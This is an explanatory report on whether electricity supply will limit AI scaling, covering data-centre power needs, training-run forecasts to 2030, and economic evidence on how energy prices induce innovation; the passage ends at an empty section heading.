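# Will AI's electricity demand induce energy innovation fast enough to avoid constraining scaling?

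## What would it mean for electricity to limit AI scaling?

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from data and answer users by performing enormous numbers of simple calculations on specialised chips, which run on electricity. Developers call the amount of calculation *compute*. They have made models more capable partly by *scaling*, which means increasing compute and data with each generation. As a result, the electrical power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year. Power plants, transmission lines and the factories that make their equipment grow much more slowly, and new energy technologies have often grown more slowly still. People who follow AI therefore disagree about whether electricity will soon hold scaling back, or whether the demand and the money behind it will lead to enough new supply.

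### What a data centre does with electricity

A data centre is a building or campus full of computers. According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*, it uses electricity for the servers that do the computing, data storage, networking equipment and cooling, among other things. AI data centres pack their chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), close together, and the chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates in *AI energy use* that the GPUs account for only about 40% of such a site's power. Much of the rest is used to remove the heat.

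An ordinary data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts (MW, millions of watts). A large AI centre can draw more than 100 MW, which the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, says is as much as 100,000 households use. The largest site under construction could use as much as 2 million households do.

Watts measure power, the rate of electricity use at a given moment, and watt-hours measure energy, the total used over time. For example, a 40-watt bulb that burns for five hours uses 200 watt-hours, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity*. For AI, the convenient units are the gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) and the terawatt-hour (TWh, a trillion watt-hours). A constant draw of 1 GW for a year uses 8.76 TWh. Data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, equivalent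 to a steady draw of about 55 GW.

Confusing average demand with peak demand causes trouble, as comparisons between data centers and homes show. A gigawatt supplies 750,000 American homes according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, and around a million according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) equates a larger load, the 1.2 GW planned for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, with only 313,000 homes. The first two figures fit a household's average use of about 1.2 kilowatts. The third implies nearly 4 kilowatts per home, which makes sense only for homes at their peak. Grid operators have to plan for the peak, because a region can have ample energy over the year and still lack power on a few hot afternoons.

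### Training models and running them

Training is the stage at which a model learns patterns from its data. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a *frontier training run*, which trains one of the most capable models of its time, now involves around 10²⁶ calculations. The final training of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That is a small amount of energy for a country to supply, but the developer needs it within a few months and usually in one place, so the run draws a lot of power. The biggest runs had passed 100 MW by the time of Grok 4.

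Running a finished model for its users is called *inference*. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. AI agents, which carry out long tasks for users, use far more, and AI has a great many users. Developers also use compute for experiments and for models they never release. Epoch AI, working with the electricity research institute EPRI, estimated that training, experiments and inference each use roughly a third of AI's power.

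The split matters because the three uses make different demands on the grid. A company can serve its customers from many medium-sized sites, wherever it finds spare electricity. A training run needs its chips to work in sync, which is easiest when they are in one place. A shortage of large blocks of power would therefore limit training before it limited customer use.

Developers want larger training runs mainly because larger runs have produced more capable models. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in 2025 that the capabilities of models "continue to grow predictably" with the compute and energy that go into training. Anthropic was arguing for more American power supply, so it had an interest in the claim, but models had been improving with scale for years. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024, Epoch AI thought that continued scaling might bring an advance by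 the end of the decade as large as the one from GPT-2, which produced rudimentary text in 2019, to GPT-4, which could solve sophisticated problems in 2023.

Efficiency gains have slowed the growth in AI's electricity demand but not stopped it. According to Epoch AI, since mid-2024 the record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven. Each year, power therefore grows about 2.3 times and computing capacity about 3.3 times. The ratio between them, a little over 1.4, is close to what the 40% yearly improvement in AI chips' energy efficiency would produce.

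### The test for a binding constraint

An input is a *binding constraint* on scaling when having more of it, and of nothing else, would speed scaling up. Electricity is binding if an AI developer that received an extra gigawatt tomorrow, connected and ready to use, would train a larger model or finish the next one earlier with the same chips, buildings, money and staff. It is not binding if the gigawatt would sit idle for lack of chips, however high the electricity bill. If the whole gigawatt would go to serving customers, the power shortage limits the company's sales and affects scaling only indirectly, through the revenue that pays for later training runs.

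Some heads of large companies have come close to saying that electricity limits AI scaling. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* discusses Mark Zuckerberg's remark on a podcast that Meta would probably build bigger clusters of chips if it could get the energy. Satya Nadella of Microsoft went further in 2025, according to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, calling power his biggest issue and warning of "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory" that he could not plug in. Chips that a company has paid for and cannot switch on would be about the clearest possible evidence of a limit. But Nadella was answering a question about whether the industry would soon have too much compute, and a large buyer of chips is more comfortable citing a shortage of power than a shortage of customers. He was also complaining about a shortage of finished buildings close to power, so more electricity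 alone would not have helped him.

The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last through at least the end of 2027. As long as this shortage limits chip production, more electricity cannot increase the number of chips. Whether electricity limits scaling may therefore vary by company and by year.

Companies can often get around a shortage by spending more. When xAI opened its data centre in Memphis in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. Works in Progress recounts that xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines next to it, and Ostrovsky reports that xAI had a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days. Grid power would have been cheaper and cleaner, but it could hardly have brought the model forward by much, since the whole project took only four months. The shortage of grid power mainly raised the project's cost.

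Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres, but that *interconnection* is scarce. Interconnection is the study, approval and construction needed to connect a power plant or a large user to the grid. On that view, more connections might allow scaling to continue without new power plants, at least for a while, but new plants would not help unless they were connected.

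Epoch AI has used another form of the test. It conservatively estimated the future supply of each input, then calculated the largest training run that supply would allow, assuming a run lasts two to nine months. The input that allows the smallest run is the most likely to limit scaling. This method makes electricity and chips directly comparable, which executives' remarks do not. It does not establish whether anyone will want to spend enough to train the largest run that supply allows, and a supply that is sufficient in 2030 could still fall short in earlier years.

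### Total power, one site, one run

A claim that AI is short of power can refer to any of three quantities. One is the total power of all AI data centres, which Epoch AI estimates at about 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York state. If this total stopped growing, every use of AI would be affected, but a developer could still enlarge its biggest training run by giving less power to inference and experiments.

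The power available at a single site is a separate matter and depends on local conditions. A Meta data centre due in early 2028 will start at 1.7 GW, about the peak demand of Seattle. The largest power plant in the United States has a capacity of around 7 GW. The chief executive of NextEra, the country's largest utility, has said that some places could readily take 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work".

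Scaling depends most on the power available to the largest single training run, which can be split across several sites (*decentralised training*). Google has already trained models across several campuses. Epoch AI worked out how a 10 GW run could be spread over 23 American sites linked by 4,800 km of optical fibre, and found that the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. Decentralised training is harder to engineer, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer big campuses while they can get them. Even so, the capacity of a local grid does not set a firm limit on the size of a training run.

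### Inventing, building and needing less

If electricity runs short, companies and governments can respond in three broad ways. They can invent or improve energy technology, such as new kinds of nuclear reactor or batteries that last for days. They can build more of what engineers already know how to build. Or they can use less power, for example through more efficient chips or by cutting a data centre's use when the grid is strained.

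*Induced innovation* is economists' term for invention or improvement brought about by higher prices or larger demand. News of the AI boom tends to confuse it with building more of what already exists. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA, which is strong evidence that demand gets existing machines built but no evidence that it gets new ones invented. A first large order for a young technology can add capacity and also help the technology advance. A data centre operator recently signed for the largest battery project ever by energy capacity, four times the previous record, and the IEA regards the deal as helping to bring long-duration storage to market.

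More efficient chips use less power for a given amount of compute, and developers have so far used the savings to build larger models. Efficiency therefore still helps scaling, because a fixed supply of electricity can support a larger run, but the industry's total consumption is unlikely to fall. Data centres can also make room for growth by using less power when demand on the grid is highest. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that they could use 76 GW of spare capacity on the American grid if they cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, with the cuts made during those peak hours. This capacity exists because grids are built to meet peak demand and are underused the rest of the time.

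### Three clocks and two horizons

Of the timescales involved, AI's is the shortest. Epoch AI (2025) found that the power used for frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year, and that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less.

Power equipment and grid connections take years to obtain. The typical American power plant completed in 2024 took 55 months to go from requesting a connection to commercial operation, according to Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025), compared with 36 months for plants completed in 2015 and 22 for those completed in 2008. The median for plants that opened in 2025 was five years. These figures cover only completed power plants, and data centres wait in a separate queue. Of the capacity that requested a connection between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025, the American Public Power Association reports. In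 *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the IEA analyst Natalie Kauf gives a timescale of two to six years for turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. If AI's power needs doubled every year, they would grow 32-fold in the five years it takes to bring a typical plant into service.

New energy technologies are slower still, and many have taken decades to go from invention to large-scale use. Batteries are one of the successes. Their price fell by 98.8% between 1990 and 2024, according to Works in Progress, but that means it halved only about every five years.

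Whether electricity supply grows fast enough depends on the date considered. By 2030, the largest training runs may need 4 to 16 GW, if Epoch AI's forecast holds. A power plant whose owner applies for a grid connection at the end of 2026 and waits the median five years would connect at the end of 2031, a year too late. Supply is therefore fast enough for 2030 if projects already under way, generators at data centres and electricity savings let training runs grow as quickly as chips and money allow. A new technology can help by then only if its developers are already close to selling it.

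The mid-2030s are far enough away to allow time for building new factories and transmission lines, and for deploying reactors or storage systems that are now at the demonstration stage. Demand could also be much larger by then. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) estimates that if growth continued at its present pace, American AI data centres would need about 500 GW by 2035 and would use more electricity than all American customers buy today. Supply would be growing fast enough if it could support as much AI growth as chips, money and public consent allowed, which could be well short of that figure.

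A power shortfall can be small or large at either date. If power use doubles every year, a developer with half the power it planned for is about a year behind, and one with a quarter is two years behind, unless it finds a way to do the same training with less power.

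## How much power will AI and its largest training runs need by 2030?

Whether electricity supply keeps up by 2030 depends partly on how much power AI developers want. The power a single training run needs depends on how much computation it involves, how long it lasts and how efficient its chips are. Analysts have measured how fast each is changing.

### The power of one training run

Developers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point. The power a run needs is:

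*power = compute ÷ (run length × chip efficiency × utilisation) × overhead*

Dividing compute by run length gives the number of operations the chips must complete each second. Chip efficiency is the most operations per second that a chip can perform for each watt it draws. Chips fall well short of that maximum, partly because they wait for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation is the share they reach, which is 30 to 40% in most large training runs according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for EPRI. Overhead is the ratio of the site's total power to the chips' power, and it covers cooling, networking and the rest of the servers.

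xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, makes a good test, because more is known about its training than about that of most large models. EPRI estimates that training took roughly 4×10²⁶ FLOP and perhaps 120 days, or 10.4 million seconds. The chips therefore had to complete about 3.9×10¹⁹ operations a second, and at 40% utilisation they needed a maximum speed of 9.6×10¹⁹. xAI used Nvidia's H100 chip, which manages up to 1.4×10¹² operations per second per watt, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). That makes 69 megawatts for the chips. An H100 draws 700 watts itself, but a large cluster needs around 1,500 watts for each one, so the whole site would draw about 148 MW. The peak capacity of xAI's site in Memphis was in fact around 150 MW. The match is partly luck, since 30% utilisation would have given 197 MW.

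Because the equation only multiplies and divides, yearly growth rates combine in the same way. If compute grows 4-fold a year, chip efficiency 1.4-fold and run length 1.25-fold, power grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.25), or about 2.3, each year. Utilisation and overhead don't affect this rate as long as they stay the same. EPRI found no clear trend in utilisation and too little evidence to project a change in overhead.

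The latest measurements are somewhat higher. The compute used to train leading language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and Epoch AI found that their training time has grown about 1.4 times a year. With chip efficiency still improving 1.4 times a year, power would grow by 5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.4), or about 2.6 times a year. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for compute growth is 4 to 6 times a year, and that uncertainty alone gives a range of 2.0 to 3.1 for power growth. The rate of 2.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, from the hardware developers used, is within that range and depends on fewer assumptions.

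Run length cannot go on growing at this rate. A developer that wants a model by a certain date can start early with today's chips and methods, or start later with better ones. Epoch AI estimates that each year, better algorithms make a given amount of compute about 3 times as productive, and a given sum of money buys 1.35 times as much computing performance. Starting a year later therefore makes each day of training about 4.05 times as productive. For a fixed finish date, the result of a run lasting *L* years is proportional to *L* ÷ 4.05ᴸ, which is greatest when *L* is 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.715 years (8.6 months). This matches Epoch AI's median estimate of the longest run worth doing. On current trends, the leading runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

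Once training runs stop getting longer, power will have to grow about 3.6x a year for compute to keep growing 5x a year. If power keeps growing 2.6x a year, compute growth will slow to about 3.6x a year.

### The forecast of 4 to 16 GW

EPRI expects the largest training runs to draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Epoch AI's researchers started from a trend line through the power used to train the five largest models of each period, then raised it to represent the run drawing the most power rather than the typical one. They estimated about 80 MW for the beginning of 2025.

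They then chose a range for the yearly growth of each factor in the equation: 3.6 to 4.9 times for compute, 1.33 to 1.52 for chip efficiency and 1.1 to 1.2 for run length. They drew a random value from each range many times and calculated the growth in power each time. The median was 2.6 times a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. Starting from 80 MW, five years of growth would give 4.1 GW at 2.2 times a year, about 9.5 GW at the median rate and 16.4 GW at 2.9 times a year.

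The range is wide because annual growth differs by a third between the two ends, which compounds to a factor of four over five years. Compute contributes the most uncertainty, since growth of 4.9 times a year rather than 3.6 would make it nearly five times larger by 2030. The upper figure for chip efficiency assumes that developers switch to less precise arithmetic, which would halve the power needed over the same period.

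The range of estimates reflects disagreement about what developers will do when training runs stop getting much longer. If they buy more chips to keep compute growing at the old rate, power demand will rise toward the top of the range. If they let compute grow more slowly, power demand will probably follow its historical trend to about 4 GW. EPRI considers the higher growth rates less likely to be achievable.

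Demand could also fall below 4 GW, because the range assumes that either compute keeps growing at least 3.6-fold a year or power keeps following its past trend. xAI's 150 MW Memphis cluster cost an estimated $7 billion. EPRI expects each dollar of AI investment to keep buying about the same amount of power, because chips are improving at similar rates per dollar and per watt. At the Memphis cluster's cost per watt, a 4 GW cluster would cost about $190 billion and a 16 GW cluster about $750 billion. If no company is willing to spend $190 billion on a single cluster, demand would probably be below 4 GW, unless the company trains on clusters it has built for several purposes.

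Epoch AI found in separate data on AI supercomputers that power needs had doubled every year. At that rate, the largest supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 GW, which is inside the range.

### The sites built since the forecast

Evidence about individual runs has become scarce since the forecast came out. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts the largest run in Epoch AI's database, and in August 2026 the record was still just over 100 MW. EPRI's growth rates would put the largest run at 180 to 230 MW by the start of 2026 and at 390 to 670 MW by the start of 2027. The record has probably stayed flat mainly because many developers do not publish enough for anyone to estimate the power they used.

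Data centres are harder to hide, because their cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. The largest site in November 2026 was the campus Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with a capacity of about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Colossus 2, in Memphis, had 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had 824 MW. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site was doubling every ten months.

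These figures cover only the computing hardware, known as IT power. To include cooling and other equipment, Epoch AI multiplies them by about 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and Google and by 1.4 for most others. Colossus 2 would then be the largest of the three in total power. Each estimate has about an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the ranking of the largest sites is uncertain. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity of any known site, equal to 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI.

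Any of these sites could already support a larger training run than EPRI's growth rates imply for the start of 2027, if its owner devoted the whole site to one model. But owners often divide a site among many jobs or customers, so its capacity is only an upper limit on the size of a run there.

Growth in the size of the largest AI sites may already be slowing. The largest site that Epoch AI expects is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2.263 GW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months from its level in November 2026, it would reach about 3.6 GW by then. The known plans imply a doubling time of about 16 months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its tracker covers only 44% of the world's AI compute, so it may have missed a larger project. But a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so builders should already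 have broken ground on most sites due in the spring of 2028. In 2025, EPRI noticed a similar pattern in company plans, with rapid growth at first and a possible slowdown after 2027.

Extending both rates to the start of 2030 gives a rough check on the forecast. The largest site would have about 14 GW of IT power if capacity doubled every ten months, and about 5 GW if it doubled every 16 months. Both figures are within EPRI's range, but the sites now under construction suggest that the lower part is more likely.

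### The capacity of the whole industry

The largest training run uses a small share of the power that goes to AI. Epoch AI estimated the power demand of all AI data centres at 30 GW at the end of 2025. It worked out how many chips of each type five large manufacturers had sold since 2022, multiplied by each chip's rated power, and multiplied again by 2.5 for servers, networking and cooling. The result is the power these chips would need if they all ran at full speed at once, including chips that buyers had not yet installed, so it overstates the power that AI typically uses.

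In August 2025, EPRI had estimated AI's capacity at only 10 GW worldwide, half of it in the United States. Part of the gap is real growth during 2025. Another part comes from EPRI's method, which used estimates from mid-2024 and early 2025 and an overhead of about 2.1 instead of 2.5. Using several growth rates, EPRI projected more than 100 GW worldwide and more than 50 GW in the United States by 2030. Recent growth in chips implied 64% a year and 120 GW, while a forecast that investment would rise only 5% a year implied 60 GW.

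That cautious case is already out of date. It assumed investment in AI data centres started at $371 billion in 2025, but according to the IEA, the largest technology companies' capital expenditure exceeded $400 billion that year and will probably rise another 75% in 2026. Growth of 64% a year would raise worldwide capacity from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to about 217 GW at the end of 2029. If the United States kept half, it would have about 108 GW. Ostrovsky similarly estimates 100 GW for American AI data centres by the end of the decade if the trend continues. For comparison, all American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

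The largest training run's power demand has grown faster than AI's total, so its share of that total has risen. A 150 MW run in early 2025 used about 1.5% of EPRI's 10 GW, and a 9.5 GW run in 2030 would use more than 4% of 217 GW. Leading developers have been able to scale their runs faster than the total because, as Epoch AI points out, they still hold only part of the world's AI compute. As their share rises, their growth will depend more on how fast the whole industry adds chips and power.

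### Anthropic's 50 GW, a year later

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025), which argued for faster permits and grid connections, estimated that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028. It based this partly on published forecasts for 2028, including one from the RAND Corporation of 117 GW worldwide, and on the United States' share of the world's data centre power use, which was almost half. Anthropic also calculated demand from its own expected needs, which were a 2 GW data centre for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. If a handful of American companies did the same, training the leading models would take 20 to 25 GW, and many experts expected inference to need at least as much.

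The total still looks reasonable. If half of the 30 GW at the end of 2025 was in the United States, growth of 64% a year would take the country past 50 GW during 2028. Some earlier forecasts were too low. Anthropic cited a 2023 forecast that put the world's AI data centres at 14 to 19 GW in 2028, but they had passed that level by the end of 2025.

Anthropic's forecasts for single training runs look too early, though a 2 GW site in 2027 is plausible. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have 1,531 MW of IT power that year, or about 2.1 GW with cooling. In 2028, the largest site under construction would draw about 2.7 GW in total, little more than half of the 5 GW that Anthropic expected, so a 5 GW run would have to be spread over at least two sites. Anthropic had already moved the date back once. According to EPRI, it predicted earlier in 2025 that leading runs would need 5 GW by 2027, spread over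 a network of sites.

### Why the IEA expects so much less

In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Their share of the world's electricity would rise from about 1.5% now to around 3%, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). The 2030 projection is equivalent to an average of 108 GW over the year, about the same as the extrapolation for AI in the United States alone, even though the IEA's figure covers all data centres worldwide.

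| Estimate | What it counts | How its makers reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 16 GW in 2030 (EPRI) | Peak power of the largest training run | Trends in compute, chips and run length |
| 30 GW at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Capacity needed by all AI chips sold | Chip sales |
| 50 GW by 2028 (Anthropic) | Capacity for AI in the United States | Published forecasts and company plans |
| 100 GW by the end of the decade (Ostrovsky) | Power demand of AI data centres in the United States | Trend |
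| 950 TWh in 2030 (IEA) | Yearly consumption of all data centres worldwide | Forecast that allows for bottlenecks |

Most of the IEA's total is for uses other than AI, such as storing files, streaming video and running companies' ordinary software. AI-focused data centres accounted for only about 15% of consumption in 2024. EPRI reports that all data centres used 415 TWh that year, so the AI-focused ones used about 62 TWh. The IEA says their consumption grew 50% in 2025, which would bring it to roughly 93 TWh, and expects it to triple from that level by 2030, to about 280 TWh.

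The 93 TWh for 2025 is an average draw of less than 11 GW. This is far below the 30 GW of capacity at the end of the year, partly because capacity grew quickly and its average for the year was much lower. Some of the chips were not yet running, and those that were did not always draw their full rated power; EPRI cites an estimate of about 70% for AI servers. The IEA's category may also leave out AI chips in data centres that mainly do other work.

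The forecasts still differ substantially after these adjustments. At 70% of capacity, 100 GW of American AI data centres would use about 610 TWh a year, more than twice what the IEA's growth rate implies for AI-focused sites worldwide. Ostrovsky extends a trend, while the IEA expects shortages of equipment, grid connections, advanced chips and finance to slow growth in AI-focused consumption to about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. The IEA says demand could be much higher after 2030, once investment has relieved the shortages.

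This makes the IEA's figure a poor test of whether there will be enough electricity. It estimates how much data centres will consume after delays of every kind, and they might use more if power were easier to get. The trend figures are closer to what developers would like to use, but they extrapolate a rate of spending that investors may not support. We can't attribute the difference between the two to electricity alone, since the IEA's bottlenecks also include memory chips and money.

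## Do higher energy prices and demand speed up invention?

A shortage of electricity would make better energy technology more valuable, and economists have long argued that people invent more of whatever has become valuable. They have tested this mainly on changes in fuel prices, starting with the oil crises of the 1970s. Their estimates give some idea of how strongly and how quickly invention responds.

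### Scarce inputs and large markets

The economist John Hicks proposed the idea of induced innovation in 1932. He wrote that a change in relative prices spurs invention, particularly invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive" (quoted in Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, 1999, *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*). A factor is any input to production, such as labour, machinery or energy. By this reasoning, if electricity became more expensive relative to chips, engineers would put more effort into designing chips that use less electricity.

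Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, later separated two reasons why inventors follow the market. The *price effect* is that inventors prefer to work on technologies whose products sell for more, which favours whatever is scarce. The *market-size effect* is that they prefer technologies that more people will use, which favours whatever is plentiful or growing. When an input becomes scarce, the two effects pull in opposite directions, because its price rises while the market for technologies that use it shrinks. In Acemoglu's model, the market-size effect is stronger if other inputs can easily replace the scarce one, and the price effect is stronger if they can't.

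AI's electricity demand encourages invention mainly by enlarging the market. A company developing a new kind of reactor or geothermal well can now hope to sell many gigawatts to data centres, even if the price of a kilowatt-hour stays the same. Demand also acts through price, because AI companies will pay extra to get power sooner. But that premium goes mostly to equipment ready to install, so it does less to encourage technologies still years from sale.

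Most of the evidence comes from changes in fuel prices, which affect both the price of alternatives and the demand for them. When gas gets more expensive, solar farm owners can charge more for electricity and solar developers find more customers. So the studies are only a partial guide to how a surge in demand would affect invention.

### Energy prices and American patents

The standard estimate comes from *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, by the economist David Popp (2002). It uses US patent data from 1970 to 1994, which cover the oil shocks and the fall in prices that followed, and sorts the patents into 11 technologies. *They Don't Invent Them Like They Used To* (Popp 2005) lists them. Six supply energy: coal liquefaction, coal gasification, solar energy, solar batteries, fuel cells and the use of waste as fuel. The other five save energy: the reuse of waste heat, heat exchangers,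 heat pumps, Stirling engines and the continuous casting of metal. Nuclear reactors, gas turbines and geothermal wells are not on the list.

Popp dated each patent by its year of application, because inventors have good reason to apply early, since protection runs from the application date and applying costs little. Popp then measured each technology's share of all successful American applications that year, rather than its number of patents. If a change in patent law led everyone to file 5% more patents, the number of solar energy patents would rise without changing solar's share.

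The regression related that share to energy prices and other variables, including a measure of the stock of useful knowledge inventors had to build on. Popp constructed this measure from citations, since patents cite earlier patents on related inventions. If later inventors often cited the solar patents of a certain year, Popp took those patents to be more useful and gave them more weight. He gave older patents less weight because their ideas become obsolete.

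Higher prices and better existing knowledge both led to more patents. Popp estimated a long-run elasticity of 0.354, so a lasting 10% rise in energy prices would eventually raise the energy technologies' share of patents by about 3.4%. At that rate, prices would have to rise about sevenfold and stay there to double the share, a far larger increase than any in the data.

The result depends on how Popp measured knowledge. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, reports that the price elasticity was negative when a simple time trend replaced the stock of knowledge. Popp's explanation is that research productivity falls fastest when inventors are doing the most research, which is also when prices are high, so a regression that ignores this decline hides the effect of prices. That is plausible, but a critic could reasonably want evidence for the price effect that does not depend on citation counts.

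Knowledge may also matter more than prices. In Popp's 1999 working paper, which divided the patents into 22 technologies, changes in the productivity of research moved patenting by 6.8% in an average year, while changes in energy prices moved it by 3.4%.

### How quickly inventors respond

Inventors care about future prices, which they guess from past ones. Popp assumed that they give this year's price a weight of 1, last year's a weight of λ, the year before that a weight of λ², and so on. A λ close to 1 means they change their expectations slowly. Popp estimated λ at 0.829.

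Suppose the price rises and stays high. After *n* years, counting the first, the *n* most recent prices are all at the new level. Their weights add up to 1 + λ + … + λⁿ⁻¹, which equals (1 − λⁿ) ÷ (1 − λ). All the weights together, back to the distant past, add up to 1 ÷ (1 − λ). Dividing the two gives the share of the full effect that arrives within *n* years:

*share = 1 − λⁿ*

With λ at 0.829, half of the effect arrives within 3.7 years, and the average lag is about 4.8 years. *Lessons From Patents* swaps these figures, giving a median of 4.86 years and a mean of 3.71.

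The table applies the formula to a lasting 50% rise in energy prices. The last column multiplies the share by 0.354 × ln 1.5 and converts the result back into a percentage.

| Years since the price rose | Share of the full effect | Rise in energy technologies' share of patents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 31% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 61% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 85% | 12.9% |
| Eventually | 100% | 15.4% |

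If such a rise began at the start of 2027, energy patenting would be about 8% higher by the end of 2030. That is a fast response for research, but it is small compared with the growth in AI's power demand, which might increase several-fold over the same years.

Patents may respond quickly to energy prices partly because some of the inventions already exist. In the 1999 working paper, patents on supply technologies responded strongly to the current year's energy price, and the estimated effect of the previous year's price was negative. Popp suggested that companies had known how to make some of these technologies before the crisis and took them "off the shelf" once energy was expensive enough. If so, the first wave of patents after a shock overstates how much new thinking the shock caused. AI's demand could likewise lead companies to take up existing reactor and storage designs fairly quickly,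 but that would be a one-time gain.

### Why solar patents fell before energy prices did

American inventors filed 10 successful solar energy patent applications in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975, according to *Lessons From Patents*. In Popp's updated count from 2005, the number peaked at 375 in 1977. Energy prices kept rising until 1981, but by then the number had fallen to 220, and in 1990 it was 28.

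Popp attributes the fall in patenting to diminishing returns. Inventors pursue the most promising ideas first, so each later idea is harder to find or worth less. The Reagan administration cut federal energy research in the 1980s, but Popp rejected falling political support as the explanation because patenting began to fall under President Carter, when support was at its highest.

The 2005 paper tested this by counting how often later inventors cited each patent. A new patent received 3.4% fewer citations when the stock of existing patents in its field was 10% larger, and 1.4% fewer when the number of patents granted in the same year was 10% larger. The decline was largest in solar energy because the field grew so fast. Its stock of knowledge at the peak was 16 times its lowest level, and a patent granted at the peak was expected to receive 23% fewer citations than one granted when the stock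 was average. In heat exchangers, an established field that grew gradually, the difference was about two percentage points.

A sudden rush of AI money into a small field could have the same problem, with each additional research project contributing less than the one before. Public research might help somewhat. Popp found that private patents citing a government patent received 13% more citations than others, which suggests that government laboratories can give inventors new ideas to build on.

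### Air conditioners in the Sears catalogue

Patents record inventions, including many that never become products. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins instead studied products Americans could buy. They collected data on 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters, mostly from Sears catalogues published between 1958 and 1993. They used the data to estimate how the cost of making a product depended on its cooling or heating capacity and its energy use, and how that relationship changed over time.

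This let Newell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. Manufacturers might become able to make a product that is both cheaper and more efficient, which is an improvement in the overall rate of innovation. Efficiency might become cheaper to add relative to other features, which is a change in the direction of innovation. Or manufacturers might offer more of the efficient models they already knew how to make. They allowed three years for a change in energy prices to affect the catalogue, because introducing new appliance models typically takes at least that long.

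Energy prices had no detectable effect on the overall rate of innovation, but they affected its direction for some products. The clearest effect was that the mix of models for sale shifted towards more efficient ones as energy prices rose. This response grew substantially after the government required labels showing each product's energy efficiency. A sizeable part of the improvement in efficiency would have happened anyway. In the working-paper version of the study, the total cost of buying and running the products fell by half for air conditioning and about a fifth for water heating.

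These findings are less encouraging than Popp's. Much of the apparent energy-saving innovation in the shops came from manufacturers choosing among options that already existed, which is closer to building more of a known technology than to inventing a new one. But home appliances are a hard test for Hicks's idea, because few households work out the running cost of a water heater, whereas an AI company knows exactly how much power its chips draw.

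### Other countries and the car industry

Popp's estimate comes from the United States alone, so something else that happened there in the 1970s could have influenced it. *The Impact of Energy Prices on Green Innovation* (Ley, Stucki and Woerter, 2016) covers ten manufacturing industries in 18 rich countries over 30 years. Its green patents include those for renewable and nuclear energy, cleaner combustion, fuel-efficient transport and pollution control. The study uses energy prices for each industry, which lets it compare industries within the same country and year, so a recession or new research subsidy that affects the whole country does not distort the comparison.

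Ley and colleagues found that when average energy prices over the previous five years were 10% higher, the number of green inventions was 3.4% higher, almost exactly what Popp's long-run elasticity implies. The match is partly a coincidence, since the two studies cover different technologies and measure the response differently, but it makes a much larger or smaller effect less likely. The effect also grew when Ley and colleagues allowed more time between the price change and the invention, which fits the gradual response Popp found.

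The ratio of green to other inventions rose by more, 4.8%, which implies that other inventions fell by a little over 1%. Some of the extra green research may therefore have replaced other research, as one would expect if companies have a limited number of engineers.

Philippe Aghion and co-authors found a similar response in the car industry, using patents from 1978 to 2007. According to Ley and colleagues' summary of the study, higher energy prices led carmakers to invent more clean technology, especially those that held many patents on conventional engines. Fuel taxes had about the same effect as other changes in fuel prices. An industry built around an old technology can therefore at least partly change direction when its customers' costs change.

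### The people who do the inventing

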